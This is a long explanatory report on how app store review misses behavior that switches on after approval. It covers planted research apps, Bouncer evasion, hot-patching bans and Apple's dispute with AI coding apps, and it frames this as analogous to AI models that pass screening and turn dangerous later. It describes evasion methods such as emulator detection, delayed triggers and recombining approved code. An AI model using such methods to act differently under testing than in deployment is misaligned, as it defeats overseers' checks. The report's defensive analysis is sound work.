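# Screening Apps and AI Models for Behavior That Appears Only After Approval

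## What store review examines and what can change after approval

An app store is an online catalog from which people install software on their devices. The two best-known for phones are Apple's App Store, for the iPhone and iPad, and Google Play, the main store for Android. Apple and Google inspect apps before publishing them. This inspection, called store review, is done by both software and people, and an app that fails it does not appear in the store.

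Some developers submit apps whose forbidden behavior does not appear during review. Apple's *App Store stopped over $7 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2024) describes photo editors and puzzle games that turned into pirate film services, illegal gambling apps or predatory lenders after review. Apple calls this bait-and-switch. People who screen AI models face a related problem, because a model can pass every test its screener runs and still become dangerous once someone downloads it, gives it a particular prompt or trains it further. App stores have dealt with their version of this problem for years and publish some figures about it.

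### From submission to update

To submit a puzzle game for the iPhone, a developer first joins Apple's developer program, and Apple verifies the developer's identity. The developer then uploads the finished game with a description, screenshots and notes for the reviewer. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require the notes to describe every new feature specifically. They also require a demo account if the game has a login, and the developer's servers must be live during the review so that the game can load. The reviewer therefore sees the game with whatever responses the developer has set the server to give that week.

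Automated checks come before human review at both Apple and Google. Trystan Kosmynka, a senior director of Apple's review team, described Apple's process in 2021, during the game company Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple. According to the Apple news site Apfelpatient, he said that every app goes through static and dynamic analysis, then a comparison with existing apps to catch copies, and then review by a person. Google also uses static and dynamic analysis. Its *Cloud-based protections* page (2020) describes an automated risk analyzer that flags suspicious apps and refers them to a security analyst.

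Static analysis means examining code without running it. A static tool can find a routine in the puzzle game that reads the user's contacts, even if no button in the first ten levels leads to it. *Vetting the Security of Mobile Apps* (2019), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organizations that check apps before their staff use them, explains that the method is attractive because it aims to cover everything the program might do, whatever the input. But the examiner usually has the compiled program, not the source code. Much Android code comes in an intermediate form that tools can translate back fairly easily. Machine code, which runs directly on the processor, is much harder to follow, and even the best tools for reading it make mistakes.

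Dynamic analysis means running the software in a controlled setting and recording which system services it calls, which permissions it uses, and what it sends over the network. NIST gives the example of a calendar app, which may have good reason to send data when it syncs. But if the user has only asked for today's appointments and the app transmits something unrelated, the tester should find out what it sent. Google adds that running an app can expose attacks that depend on a server or on downloaded code, which static analysis cannot detect. However, a test run records only the paths the program takes during that run, and NIST considers it unlikely that any set of runs will exercise all of a program's code. Testers also often use emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone, and malware increasingly detects them and hides its malicious behavior. NIST therefore recommends testing on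 real phones as well.

Then a person opens the game. AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station* describes a trial exhibit showing a reviewer's desk with two iPhones, a few iPads, two Mac computers and an Apple TV. Apple said that in 2023 its review team had over 500 people and handled about 132,500 apps a week. Spread evenly, that is about 265 apps per person per week, or some nine minutes each in a 40-hour week. A trivial update presumably takes far less time than a new banking app, but with this workload reviewers can't normally observe an app for long. According to Apple's *App Review* page, 90% of reviews take less than 24 hours from start to finish.

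If the game passes, the App Store checks the developer's digital signature and signs the app again for distribution, as Apple explains in a technical note for developers. A digital signature is a cryptographic code that becomes invalid if anyone alters the app's code. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* says that the phone checks the signature on each piece of executable code as it loads, to make sure that the app is the same as when the user installed or last updated it. The signature shows where the code came from and that nobody has tampered with it, but not what the code will do. A game with a casino hidden inside has a valid signature both before and after the casino opens. Apple describes what review adds in modest terms, writing in *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* that reviewed apps "generally operate as described" and lack obvious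 bugs.

Each new version of an app goes through review again. After that, it usually installs without any action by the user, because iPhones update apps automatically unless the owner turns this off. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists an average of 46.6 billion automatic app updates a week, compared with 0.7 billion manual ones. A problem missed in review can therefore reach an app's existing users very quickly.

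### Why a pass says little about later behavior

An app's behavior depends on its code, what the user taps, the device, the date, and what the developer's server sends back. Store review tests one version of the code under a few combinations of the other conditions.

Suppose, using some invented but moderate numbers, that the puzzle game can behave differently on each of 365 days, in each of the 175 countries and regions where the App Store operates, on 20 device models, and for new and returning players. That makes 365 × 175 × 20 × 2, or about 2.6 million situations, without counting differences in taps or server replies. A reviewer with one account, a few devices and one afternoon sees a handful of them. Automated runs cover more, but still a tiny share.

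Static analysis partly avoids this problem because it can find code that checks for December before December arrives. But finding the check doesn't reveal its purpose. Legitimate games also check the date to put snow on the title screen, and the country to pick a language. If a server makes the decision, the code shows only that the app will follow an instruction that does not exist yet. NIST notes that fully understanding what software will do is one of the classic impossible problems of computer science, and that current tools fall short even of what theory allows. Its guide concludes that no vetting process can guarantee finding all malicious behavior, and that human analysts have to stay involved.

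Review still stops known malware and plain rule-breaking, and the developer has to attach a verified name to the app. NIST judges that vetting generally improves security, but by an amount that is hard to measure.

### Four kinds of later change

Changes after approval differ in how much of the change the store could have inspected beforehand.

| Later change | What differs from the day of review | What the store had in hand at review | Does a new review come first? |
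|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant trigger in the approved code | A condition comes true, such as a date or a place | All the code involved | No |
| Server-side switch | A setting on the developer's server | The code that obeys the setting, but not its future values | No |
| New code fetched later | The program itself | Only the part that fetches and starts the new code | No |
| New version submitted for review | The program itself | The old version | Yes |

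Dormant behavior is present in the submitted app but does not run until a condition, called the trigger, is met. This is the best case for a screener because the file contains everything there is to find. For example, if the puzzle game opens its casino on March 1, the file already contained both the casino and the date check in February.

A server-side switch can serve as the trigger for dormant code, so the first two rows of the table overlap. A switch gives the developer more control than a date written into the code, which can't be changed without a new submission. With a switch, the developer can wait for approval, turn the casino on for players in one city, and turn it off again when an investigator starts to look. The app may contain only a web view, a browser window inside the app that displays whatever page the server sends, instead of the casino itself.

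Fetching new code goes further, since the store never received the harmful code. The iPhone's signature checks make this harder because they are meant to stop apps from loading unsigned program code. The checks don't cover scripts that an already approved part of the app interprets, and Apple restricts those mainly through a written rule, guideline 2.5.2.

A new version is the only change after approval that the store examines before it takes effect. A developer can still abuse this process by publishing a clean app, gathering users and then submitting a harmful update, but the reviewer can compare the update with the old version. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that AI tools flag problematic changes in updates for human reviewers, and that Apple rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025.

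Honest developers use all four every day, to run a holiday event or to try a new menu on a few users first. Apple's rule is nevertheless broad. Guideline 2.3.1(a) forbids "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features", and Apple need not show that the feature is harmful or the developer dishonest. This suits reviewers, who cannot know a developer's intentions, but it also produces rejections that look wrong to developers. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Waited Almost a Month, Only to Get Rejected for "Hidden Features"*, the maker of a social alarm clock lists the app's functions and insists that the charge does not fit. Apple's reasons are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Because a rejection for hidden features does not establish fraud, the totals cannot be read as counts of fraudulent developers.

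### What the stores' own totals show

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, about 1,040 an hour around the clock. The pace was similar in June 2026, when Apple said at its developer conference that over 1,000 apps arrive every hour. *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood* (Burkhardt, 2026) repeats that statement and attributes the volume to AI tools that make apps much faster to build. The 2024 figures in the table come from Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025).

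| Apple's count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | nearly 6.9 million | over 7.7 million | over 9.1 million |
| Submissions rejected, all reasons | over 1.7 million | over 1.9 million | over 2 million |
| Submissions rejected for hidden or undocumented features | over 38,000 | over 43,000 | over 22,000 |
| Bait-and-switch | 40,000 apps "removed or rejected" | over 17,000 apps removed | nearly 59,000 apps removed |

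The figures in the bottom row don't show a dip followed by a surge, because they count different things. The 2023 figure covers both published apps that Apple removed and submissions it rejected from developers who had engaged in bait-and-switch, and may include those developers' other apps. The 2024 and 2025 figures count only removals for bait-and-switch itself. They are more comparable, but Apple described them differently. For 2024, it referred to risky software disguised as innocuous apps. For 2025, it referred to apps that changed after review to commit financial fraud. That category sounds narrower, but its figure is more than three times as large. The increase could reflect more fraud, better detection, or a decision to classify as bait-and-switch what Apple had previously counted as something else. For 2024, Apple also reported over 37,000 removals for "fraudulent activity" without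 explaining how they relate to the 17,000 for bait-and-switch.

The wording for hidden features stayed the same in all three years, so the fall from 43,000 to 22,000 is within one category. The rate fell from about 56 in 10,000 submissions to 24. Apple does not explain whether fewer developers hid features, reviewers found fewer of them, or reviewers cited another guideline instead. The figures count submissions, so a developer who submits the same app five times can add five to the total.

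Apple reports removing 166,899 apps in 2025, apparently twice the 82,509 that heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report* gives for 2024, but 72,271 of the 2025 removals came from a clean-up of outdated apps. Another 90,608 fell under the fraud clause of Apple's developer agreement. The nearly 59,000 bait-and-switch apps are probably among these, though Apple does not say so.

Google publishes less on this question. *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2025* reports that Google kept over 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play that year. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and continues to recheck apps after publication. Separately, its Play Protect service scans apps on users' phones. The post gives neither the number of apps reviewed, which would be needed to calculate a rejection rate, nor the number removed from the store after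 rechecks. Apple's figure of 2 million counts submissions rather than apps, so it is not directly comparable with Google's 1.75 million.

The largest gap for both companies is that they can count the bad apps review caught but not the ones it missed, and judging how well review works takes both numbers. Apple's 59,000 removals, about 2.7% of the 2.17 million apps in its store, give a minimum for the number missed, since review had let these apps through. The count does not measure how long each app had been available, how many people had installed it, or how many similar apps are still there. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports Apple's figures and notes that fraudulent or deceptive apps still get past review from time to time. The public record does not support a much more precise statement. A rise in removals could mean either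 that review was missing more bad apps or that Apple was searching more carefully for them afterwards.

Wrongful rejections and removals are only a little easier to detect than hidden behavior that reviewers miss. In 2025 Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, but most of those developers may have fixed a real fault. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and won 423, but Apple decided the appeals itself. Counting how often reviewers miss hidden behavior would require a set of apps whose hidden behavior somebody knew before the review.

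## Research apps planted to test Apple's and Google's review

Security researchers have made small sets of this kind by writing apps with hidden behavior, submitting them as any other developer would and seeing whether the store approves them. If the store approves an app, the researchers know exactly what review missed. Most of these tests used only one or two apps, and none of the published accounts below mentions permission from the store.

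### Two apps in Apple's store

In September 2011, Apple accepted a stock-price app called InstaStock from the security researcher Charlie Miller. According to The Register's *Apple expels serial hacker for publishing iPhone exploit*, the app could also fetch unapproved code from the internet and run it, for instance to copy the photos and contacts on the phone. The iPhone's signature checks should have prevented this, but Apple had added an exception in iOS 4.3 to speed up its Safari browser, which generates some code as it runs. Miller found a mistake in the check meant to keep other apps from using the exception.

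He announced this on November 7. A few hours later Apple expelled him from its developer program, citing a clause that forbids developers from hiding or misrepresenting an app's features. Apple released a fix on November 10 and credited Miller with the discovery in *About the security content of iOS 5.0.1 Software Update*. *Apple Fixes Battery, Kernel Issues in iOS 5.0.1 Update* (Rashid, 2011) puts the time from announcement to fix at under 72 hours. The update was already in beta testing when Miller made his announcement, so Apple may have started work on the flaw earlier.

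InstaStock relied on a flaw in iOS that Apple could fix. *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) describes an app that did not need such a flaw. The Georgia Institute of Technology team modified an open-source news reader and submitted it to Apple, which approved it after seven days.

The paper explains the principle with a greeting card app. The app needs the user's contacts to send cards, and it has a good reason to send error reports to the developer's server. In the program Apple receives, no sequence of steps puts the contacts into an error report. But the developer has deliberately left a bug in the app, and after approval the developer's server uses it to make the app go straight from reading the contacts to sending them in an error report. The app runs only code that Apple has inspected and signed, but in a new order.

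A tool that checked every path through the submitted program would therefore have found nothing, because the harmful path did not exist yet. The signature check would not have helped either, since the code had not changed. The puzzle game's submitted file contained the complete hidden casino, while this program's file contained only the parts that would later be combined to produce the harmful behavior.

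The researchers then triggered the hidden actions on their own phones, without any confirmation from the user:

| Hidden action | Worked on iOS 5 | Worked on iOS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Send a text message | Yes | No |
| Send an email | Yes | No |
| Post a tweet | Yes | Yes |
| Record video with the camera | Yes | Yes |
| Dial a number | Yes | Yes |
| Switch Bluetooth on or off | Yes | Yes |
| Read the phone's identity numbers | Yes | Yes |
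| Restart the phone through a flaw in the core of the system | Yes | No |
| Crash the Safari browser | Yes | Yes |

From iOS 6 on, an app could no longer send text messages or email by pressing the "Send" button on the user's behalf, because Apple had a separate system process draw the message window. This protected users even from an app that review had wrongly approved.

The team removed the app from the store as soon as its test phones had downloaded it, and Apple's download statistics later confirmed that nobody else had. The server sent the triggering data only to those phones. The team told Apple about the method in March 2013, five months before presenting the paper. In *Greetz from academe*, a column on academic security research, Aycock (2014) commends these precautions, because anyone could have downloaded the app for a short time.

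### How far the undecidability argument goes

Wang and colleagues argue that better review would not solve the problem. A reviewer would have to find either the planted bug or the pieces of code that the attacker means to combine. Finding bugs through static analysis alone is undecidable, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. Aycock traces this point to Alan Turing's work in 1936 and Fred Cohen's later proof that no method can detect all computer viruses.

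A perfect detector of harmful programs cannot exist. In the usual proof, a programmer writes a program that runs the supposedly perfect detector on itself and does harm exactly when the result is "harmless". Either result is therefore wrong.

The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program, so Aycock goes too far in concluding, with some sarcasm, that sorting bad software from good is bound to be a fool's errand. A store can choose which errors to accept. It could reject any app its tools cannot analyze, though this would turn away honest developers. It could also require a programming language that prevents the kind of memory error the Jekyll app relied on, an option Wang and colleagues discuss, or a machine-checked proof that the app lacks a particular fault.

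The app that Apple approved was also easier to catch than the one described in the researchers' argument, because they had saved work by leaving some of the pieces in unreachable parts of the program. They concede that a reviewer might have detected this. They say that a more careful version could avoid the problem, which is plausible, but they did not submit one. The experiment showed that Apple's review missed a hard case in 2013, but only the researchers' reasoning supports the claim that no review could catch such apps.

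They recommended monitoring apps on users' phones as the apps run, since the harmful sequence first appears there. The most promising method they discussed is control-flow integrity, which checks that a running app moves between its steps only in ways the original program allows. They expected it to make Jekyll apps much harder to build but not impossible, and noted that it slowed programs down. Asking the user for permission would help less, because a person who wants to send greeting cards will let the app see their contacts, and it is then very hard to stop the app from leaking them.

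### Google's scanner in 2012

Google (2012) announced in February that a service code-named Bouncer ran every app on a simulated phone to look for hidden malicious behavior. It also said potentially malicious downloads fell 40% between the first and second halves of 2011. Like Apple's removal totals, that figure leaves out whatever the screening missed. Two teams tried to find out what Bouncer would miss.

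Miller and Jon Oberheide of Duo Security studied Bouncer, Google's scanner for Android apps. *Dissecting the Android Bouncer* (Oberheide and Miller, 2012) lists ways they considered to keep their test apps off other people's phones, such as putting a warning in the description or limiting the app to hardware that doesn't exist. Then they noticed that Bouncer ran an app when they saved the submission, before publication, so they could study the scanner without releasing anything to the public.

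Their apps reported back on the environment they ran in. Bouncer ran each app for five minutes in an emulator, with an internet connection and simulated taps, and the emulator differed from a real phone in many ways that an app could detect. In Dark Reading's *Google Play Exploits Bypass Malware Checks*, Oberheide said that he and Miller had found at least 20 ways past Bouncer and that Google had caught them "a couple times". Once, a human reviewer apparently opened an app that Bouncer had flagged, and Google suspended Miller's account.

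The pair gave Google the full details before their talk. They advised it to make the emulator harder to recognize and to avoid showing attackers which tricks had worked. Since running an unknown program will never reveal everything, they also wanted Google to make more use of what it knew about the account behind each submission. They thought Bouncer was still worth having because it would catch crude malware, though at the time it did little to stop skilled attackers.

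The other team, Nicholas Percoco and Sean Schulte of the security company Trustwave, tested whether they could gradually make an approved app malicious. They published a harmless app that blocked unwanted text messages. According to iTnews' *#BlackHat* (2012), they charged $49.95 for it, when similar apps cost $2 or less, so that nobody would install it by accident. They then added functions until the app could steal photos, contacts and messages and take part in an attack on a website. MacSurfer's *Black Hat demo* (2012) reports that the app stayed in the store for over two weeks, during which Bouncer scanned it repeatedly.

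Press accounts differ on whether Bouncer could have scanned the harmful code. *When good Android apps go bad* (2012), a CNET report, describes 11 updates with disguised functions, none of which set off an alarm. iTnews describes a channel through which developers can add functions to an installed app without submitting an update. Bouncer scanned the harmful code and failed to detect it if the code was in the updates, but may never have received it if it came through the channel. In the second case, a better scanner of submitted files would have made no difference.

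The accounts also differ on how the test ended. CNET reports that Bouncer detected the app after the researchers removed the disguise, while iTnews reports that Bouncer detected it after they made it run every second. CNET's version would be more useful because it compares results with and without the disguise, which would explain the earlier misses.

### Tests with hundreds of submissions

A much larger test covered voice apps, which Amazon calls skills and Google calls actions. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) reported on 615 of them, each written to break one of 55 content or privacy rules. A voice app's code runs on the developer's server, where Amazon and Google cannot inspect it, so a certification team has to judge the app by talking to it. The developer can also change the code after approval without another check.

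| Voice apps submitted, April 2019 to July 2020 | Submitted | Eventually approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google Assistant, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google Assistant, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon's 100% approval rate includes skills that passed only after resubmission. On first submission, Amazon approved 193 of 234 skills, or 82%. It rejected 32 for privacy violations and 9 for interface faults, so it caught a planted violation about 14% of the time. The researchers then changed the 41 rejected skills to give the forbidden reply only after a user had opened the skill several times. On the second try, 38 passed, and the other 3 needed more attempts. The same technique did not get the 233 actions that Google kept rejecting approved.

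Many of the skills hid nothing. Some asked for personal information in their opening sentence. The team concluded that testers normally tried fewer than three responses. Amazon twice rejected a skill containing hate speech, for two different reasons, then approved it unchanged on the third attempt. The researchers also submitted 20 skills from one account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all of them that day. These results mainly measure how carefully the testers looked, and are weaker evidence of how well they could find concealed behavior.

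The university's ethics board approved the study. Because people might hear the skills, the researchers put a spoken warning before the riskier content. Once a skill had passed, they removed the violation and deleted any data the skill had collected. A few members of the public enabled some of the skills, but judging by the usage data, none of them came to harm. Google rejected some actions because they looked like unfinished tests, so the warning may account for part of its better score. After the researchers reported their findings, Amazon said it had added certification checks, and Google paid them a reward.

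*When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that the design of the two voice platforms is at fault. According to the paper, certification cannot work when the platform never has a copy of the program, and a store that looks like a phone app store gives users unjustified confidence.

For *Mixed Signals* (2022), a study of how to tell who made an Android app, researchers submitted a copy of an open-source Sudoku game to Google Play. They changed only the store listing, and Google published it. The researchers took this as a sign that Google does not compare apps' code, but Google may have noticed the copy and allowed it because the game was open source. The researchers also suspected that Google gives priority to protecting popular apps. Their ethics board had approved the experiment, and they removed their test apps afterwards.

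### What one approved app proves

An approved test app proves that there is at least one way past review, but it gives very little information about how often review fails. If Apple caught 95% of apps like Jekyll, a single test app would still get through one time in 20. The published cases may also be a skewed sample, because researchers whose apps are rejected have less to publish.

Planted apps can measure how often review misses harmful apps, but even an exact rate would not show how many harmful apps are in a store. That also depends on how many are submitted, which planted apps cannot measure. Suppose review misses half of all apps with hidden harmful behavior. If one in 10,000 of Apple's 9.1 million submissions in 2025 contained such behavior, about 455 would have got through, compared with about 4,550 if it was one in 1,000.

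Cheng and colleagues easily got bad skills of their own approved, but most of the existing skills they checked were not bad. They tried out 755 children's skills already in Amazon's store and found 31, or about 4%, that broke the rules. They had picked skills that seemed more likely to collect data, so the share in the whole category may be lower. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe* came to a similar conclusion on skill squatting, in which a skill takes a name that sounds like another's to receive its users. The method worked, but the researchers found no substantial abuse of it.

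Only real cases can show whether criminals use remote switches to get past app review. *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads* (Saleh, 2026) documents 19 iPhone apps, released within 12 days, that passed review as harmless tools and were then switched remotely to a fake version of Meta's advertising manager. These apps show that criminals do use such switches against Apple's review, however many such apps exist.

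It's harder to say how many other apps of this sort exist. Tsai (2026), in *UltraMob Government Malware in the App Store*, discusses spyware from an Italian surveillance company that stayed in Apple's store for six months. He quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who writes that outsiders have no idea how unusual the case is and that it would be irresponsible to speculate. Tsai disagrees. He reasons that the people who find such apps have surely not examined much of the store and are unlikely to be just lucky guessers, so there are probably many more. He is probably right that more exist. But investigators follow leads, as Saleh did when he searched for "ads manager", so their finds are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate the total.

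### Miller's expulsion and the case for safe harbor

Apple had a fair case against Miller. SC Media's *Apple kicks bug hunter out of its developer program* reports that he admitted breaking its terms. The Next Web's *Apple kicks security researcher out of App Store after iOS vulnerability discovered* (2011) argued that he could have reported the flaw privately. His app InstaStock had also been in a public store for about two months. If Apple excused hidden features whenever a developer later called them research, fraudsters it caught could use the same excuse.

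The expulsion also hurt security. Miller told The Register that he could no longer download test versions of iOS to check whether Apple had fixed the flaws he found. Dark Reading later reported that the ban was for one year. Other researchers could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to test Apple's review.

A safe harbor is a written promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules. It could meet Apple's concern by requiring researchers to register a test before submitting an app, which a fraudster would be unlikely to do. Apple's published rule contains no such exception. In October 2026, Apple introduced a more prominent version of its ban on hidden features as guideline 2.5.19, which Heer (2026) quotes in *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*. A developer who tries to hide features in an app can lose both the app and the account.

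The promise would also have to cover failures of review, not only flaws in the phone's software. Saleh reported an earlier wave of the fake advertising apps in July 2025. According to the accounts collected by Tsai (2026) in *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store*, Apple removed those apps, but its product security team closed his report because malicious apps were outside the team's scope. Sixteen months later Saleh found the 19 new apps, and Apple removed them a day after he published.

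### A protocol for a sanctioned test

The past tests suggest how a store and outside researchers could run a better one together.

1. The researchers get written permission before they submit anything. A few people at the store hold a sealed list of the test apps and what each one hides. The reviewers don't know about the test, because knowing would change how they work.
2. The hidden behavior is harmless. An app that could have stolen contacts sends a fixed word to a test server instead. If a reviewer might come across upsetting material, the app gives a warning, and the researchers record this in case it affects the decision.
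3. Only listed phones can install the apps, and the server responds to no others. The store can also approve an app without publishing it, but the test then leaves out any scans that take place after publication.
4. The researchers count everything, including the apps that review caught. They report first submissions separately from later attempts, and note whether software or a person found the problem and how long it took. The set includes undisguised versions of the same behavior, as well as honest apps that check the date or country, to measure wrongful rejections. If review catches all of 60 varied test apps, the researchers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of apps like them.
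5. The store receives the full results at once and has an agreed period to make changes. The researchers then submit a fresh set of apps to see whether the changes worked, and publish both counts without instructions for building the apps.

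## Apple's 2017 ban on hot-patching frameworks and its use against AI coding apps

An app store that cannot predict which approved apps will become harmful can ban the tools that let apps change. It then only has to show that an app contains such a tool, not that the developer has misused it. Apple did this in March 2017 with tools such as JSPatch and Rollout, which let developers rewrite parts of an iPhone app after approval. In 2026 it applied the same rule to apps that use AI to write other apps.

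### How a script could rewrite an approved app

Hot patching changes how an installed app behaves by sending it new instructions, without a new store submission. JSPatch, a free tool that a Chinese developer released in 2015, relied on a feature of Objective-C, then a common language for iPhone apps. A running Objective-C program looks up its functions by name and can swap one for another. JSPatch added a small engine to the app that turned the commands in a JavaScript script into these lookups and swaps.

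*Hot or Not?* (Xie, 2016), an analysis for the security company FireEye, explains an example from JSPatch's author. An app shows a list and crashes if the user taps a row with no data behind it. The developer has already built the JSPatch engine into the app, which takes seven lines of code. When the app starts, it downloads a script from the developer's server that replaces the faulty function with a corrected one, so the crashes stop without Apple having reviewed the fix.

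The script was not limited to repairs. If the puzzle game had contained this engine, its developer could have replaced the function that opens the next level with one that opens a casino. A company called Rollout offered a similar ability as a service.

Developers wanted hot patching because Apple's reviews were slow. Xie puts the average wait for an update at seven days, so a bug could keep crashing an app for about a week after the developer submitted a fix. This reason is weaker now that Apple finishes most reviews within a day.

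To show the risk, FireEye took a legitimate app that used JSPatch and replaced the downloaded script with its own. With the new script, the app read information about the user's photos, copied text from the clipboard and changed the phone's Bluetooth state. The app's developer had encrypted the original script, but the researchers found the key inside the app. Some of the functions they called were private, meaning Apple reserves them for its own apps. According to Xie, only App Store policy kept other apps from using them, because the phone didn't distinguish between Apple's apps and anyone else's. The published examples came from a phone with Apple's restrictions removed, but Xie writes that FireEye had also made them work on ordinary phones.

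Xie describes three kinds of attacker:

- a dishonest developer, who can send a harmful script and withdraw it later
- the maker of an advertising component, who can hide the engine in a component that honest developers add to their apps
- someone on the network, who can intercept an unprotected download and substitute another script

Checking the developer's identity and record would help only against the dishonest developer.

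FireEye found 1,220 apps in the App Store that used JSPatch and identified none of them as malicious. That offers limited reassurance, because any of the developers could have sent a different script the next day. SC Media puts the 1,220 apps at just under 1% of a total of roughly 1.5 million, but the correct share is about 0.08%. It also quotes Sarat Pediredla, head of a London app company, who said that JSPatch would have saved his firm time and money but that the firm had decided against it for security reasons.

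### The March 2017 notices

*Apple Rejecting Apps That Use Rollout* (2017), a collection of developers' reactions, reproduces a notice that one developer received about several apps that had been in the store for years. Apple wrote that the app appeared to contain code "designed explicitly with the capability to change your app's behavior" after approval. It acknowledged that the developer might not be using this capability, but objected to what the code could do in future. An app therefore broke the rules even if it had never received a patch. Like FireEye before it, Apple also warned that an outsider could hijack a harmless script on its way to the phone.

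The notice cited two rules. Under Guideline 2.5.2, as worded in 2026, apps may not "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Read strictly, this prohibits even a downloaded bug fix. Section 3.3.2 of the developer agreement, which every developer accepts, was looser. As Xie described it in 2016, an app could download scripts if Apple's own JavaScript software ran them and they did not change the app's primary purpose. A script could therefore repair a broken list but not add a casino.

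Rollout relied on the looser text. It argued that customers used its service to fix bugs, add logging or change messages, not to add features. On March 9, after the notices, it replied that Apple had not changed its guidelines but was now interpreting them more narrowly. It said it was disappointed that Apple had acted before hearing Rollout's side, and promised to adjust its product. Rollout had a fair complaint about the wording, since the exception depended on what a script did. But describing how customers used the tool could not resolve an objection to what the tool made possible.

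Many developers feared that the ban would also cover React Native, Facebook's framework for writing much of an app in JavaScript. Microsoft's CodePush service could send new scripts to such apps. In the same collection, the developer Nick Lockwood wrote that React Native did not seem to be affected. Apple had not publicly explained the notices, but their wording suggests why, since it singles out code that passes "arbitrary parameters" to functions that can find or replace other functions. With JSPatch, a script from the server could call almost any Objective-C function on the phone. A React Native script can normally call only the native functions that the developer connected to it in the submitted app, so a reviewer can know in advance what it can reach. CodePush changed the scripts but did not add native functions.

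Other developers criticized the ban itself. Jeff Johnson complained that the notice listed commonplace functions and frightened people, when Apple could have written that it did not allow Rollout. Mike Ash objected to Apple's whole approach to private functions. He compared the ban on them to an "employees only" sign on an unlocked door. No scan can find every call to a private function, because there are endless ways to disguise one. He wanted the phone to keep sensitive functions in a separate process that checks each request, as Apple had done with the message window in iOS 6. Ash is right that this protects users better than a rule does, but it would not stop the puzzle game from becoming a casino, because a casino needs no private functions.

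### How the rule changed before and after the notices

Apple had restricted downloaded code for years before JSPatch existed, and not only for security. Before June 2010, section 3.3.2 of its developer agreement banned scripts in apps unless Apple's own software ran them. MacDailyNews' *Apple tweaks iOS developer agreement to allow use of interpreted code* (2010) reports that Apple then began to allow other scripts for minor features if it gave written consent. This helped game developers, many of whom used the scripting language Lua. MacRumors' *Apple Eases Up on Restrictions on Interpreted Code in iPhone Developer Agreement* (2010) links the earlier restrictions to a wider effort to keep other companies' "meta-platforms" from coming between Apple and app developers. Apple feared that developers would have to wait for those companies to support new iPhone features.

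Three months after the 2017 notices, Apple relaxed guideline 2.5.2 for some programming tools. *iOS partial relaxation on executing downloaded code* (Coman, 2017) quotes the new exception, which covered apps "designed to teach, develop, or test executable code" as long as users could see and edit all the source code. By 2026 Apple had narrowed the exception to "educational apps", and the part about testing code referred to students. An AI tool for building apps could have argued much more convincingly that it qualified under the 2017 wording.

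### The dispute over AI coding apps

Replit, Vibecode and Anything are "vibe coding" apps. The user describes an app in ordinary words, an AI model writes the code, and the user can try out the result. The generated program does not exist when Apple reviews the coding app, so the review cannot cover it.

In March 2026, the news site The Information reported that Apple had been blocking updates to Replit and Vibecode. According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*, Apple said it had no rule specifically against vibe coding. It cited guideline 2.5.2 and the developer agreement's limit on changing an app's primary purpose, now in section 3.3.1(B).

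| App | What Apple did | Proposed change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Blocked updates after January 2026 | Show generated apps in an outside browser | Apple approved an update in May |
| Vibecode | Blocked updates | Stop generating software for Apple devices | Apple was still blocking updates in April |
| Anything | Blocked updates from December 2025, then removed the app on March 26 | Show generated apps in a browser, which Apple refused | The app returned on April 3 but was gone again by April 6 |

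Replit had been showing generated apps in a web view. VibecodedThis' *Inside Apple's War on Vibe Coding Apps* (2026) reports that Replit argued the previews ran in an isolated virtual machine and that social media apps open links in much the same way, but Apple rejected this argument. iClarified's *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'* (2026) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, denied that the app downloads new code after approval and was ready to prove it in court. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as downloading code, since even if the program runs on a server, the page that displays it usually contains scripts that run on the phone.

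Opening the same page in a browser instead of inside the app can still improve security. An app can give pages in its own web view access to some of the phone's functions, access they would not have in an outside browser. Users can also see that they have left the app Apple approved. These would be good reasons for the change Apple wanted from Replit, but Apple's statement to MacRumors did not mention them.

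The case of Anything is harder to explain this way. MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026) reports that the app had launched in November without trouble, and that people had used it to publish thousands of apps in Apple's store. In a post quoted in 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*, its developers said they had tried four technical approaches to meet Apple's objections, and that Apple had rejected each one.

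Apple gave its reasons in a phone call, according to co-founder Dhruv Amin in AIChief's *How vibe coding app Anything is mounting a comeback*. Apple told him that Anything could download malicious code, and that a user could build a harmful app, install it without going through the store, and falsely claim that it had passed review. When Apple removed Anything for the second time, it objected to the company marketing itself as an "app maker". Changing how the app ran code could not have resolved that objection. The team began offering to build apps for people who texted their ideas, and planned a desktop program for previews.

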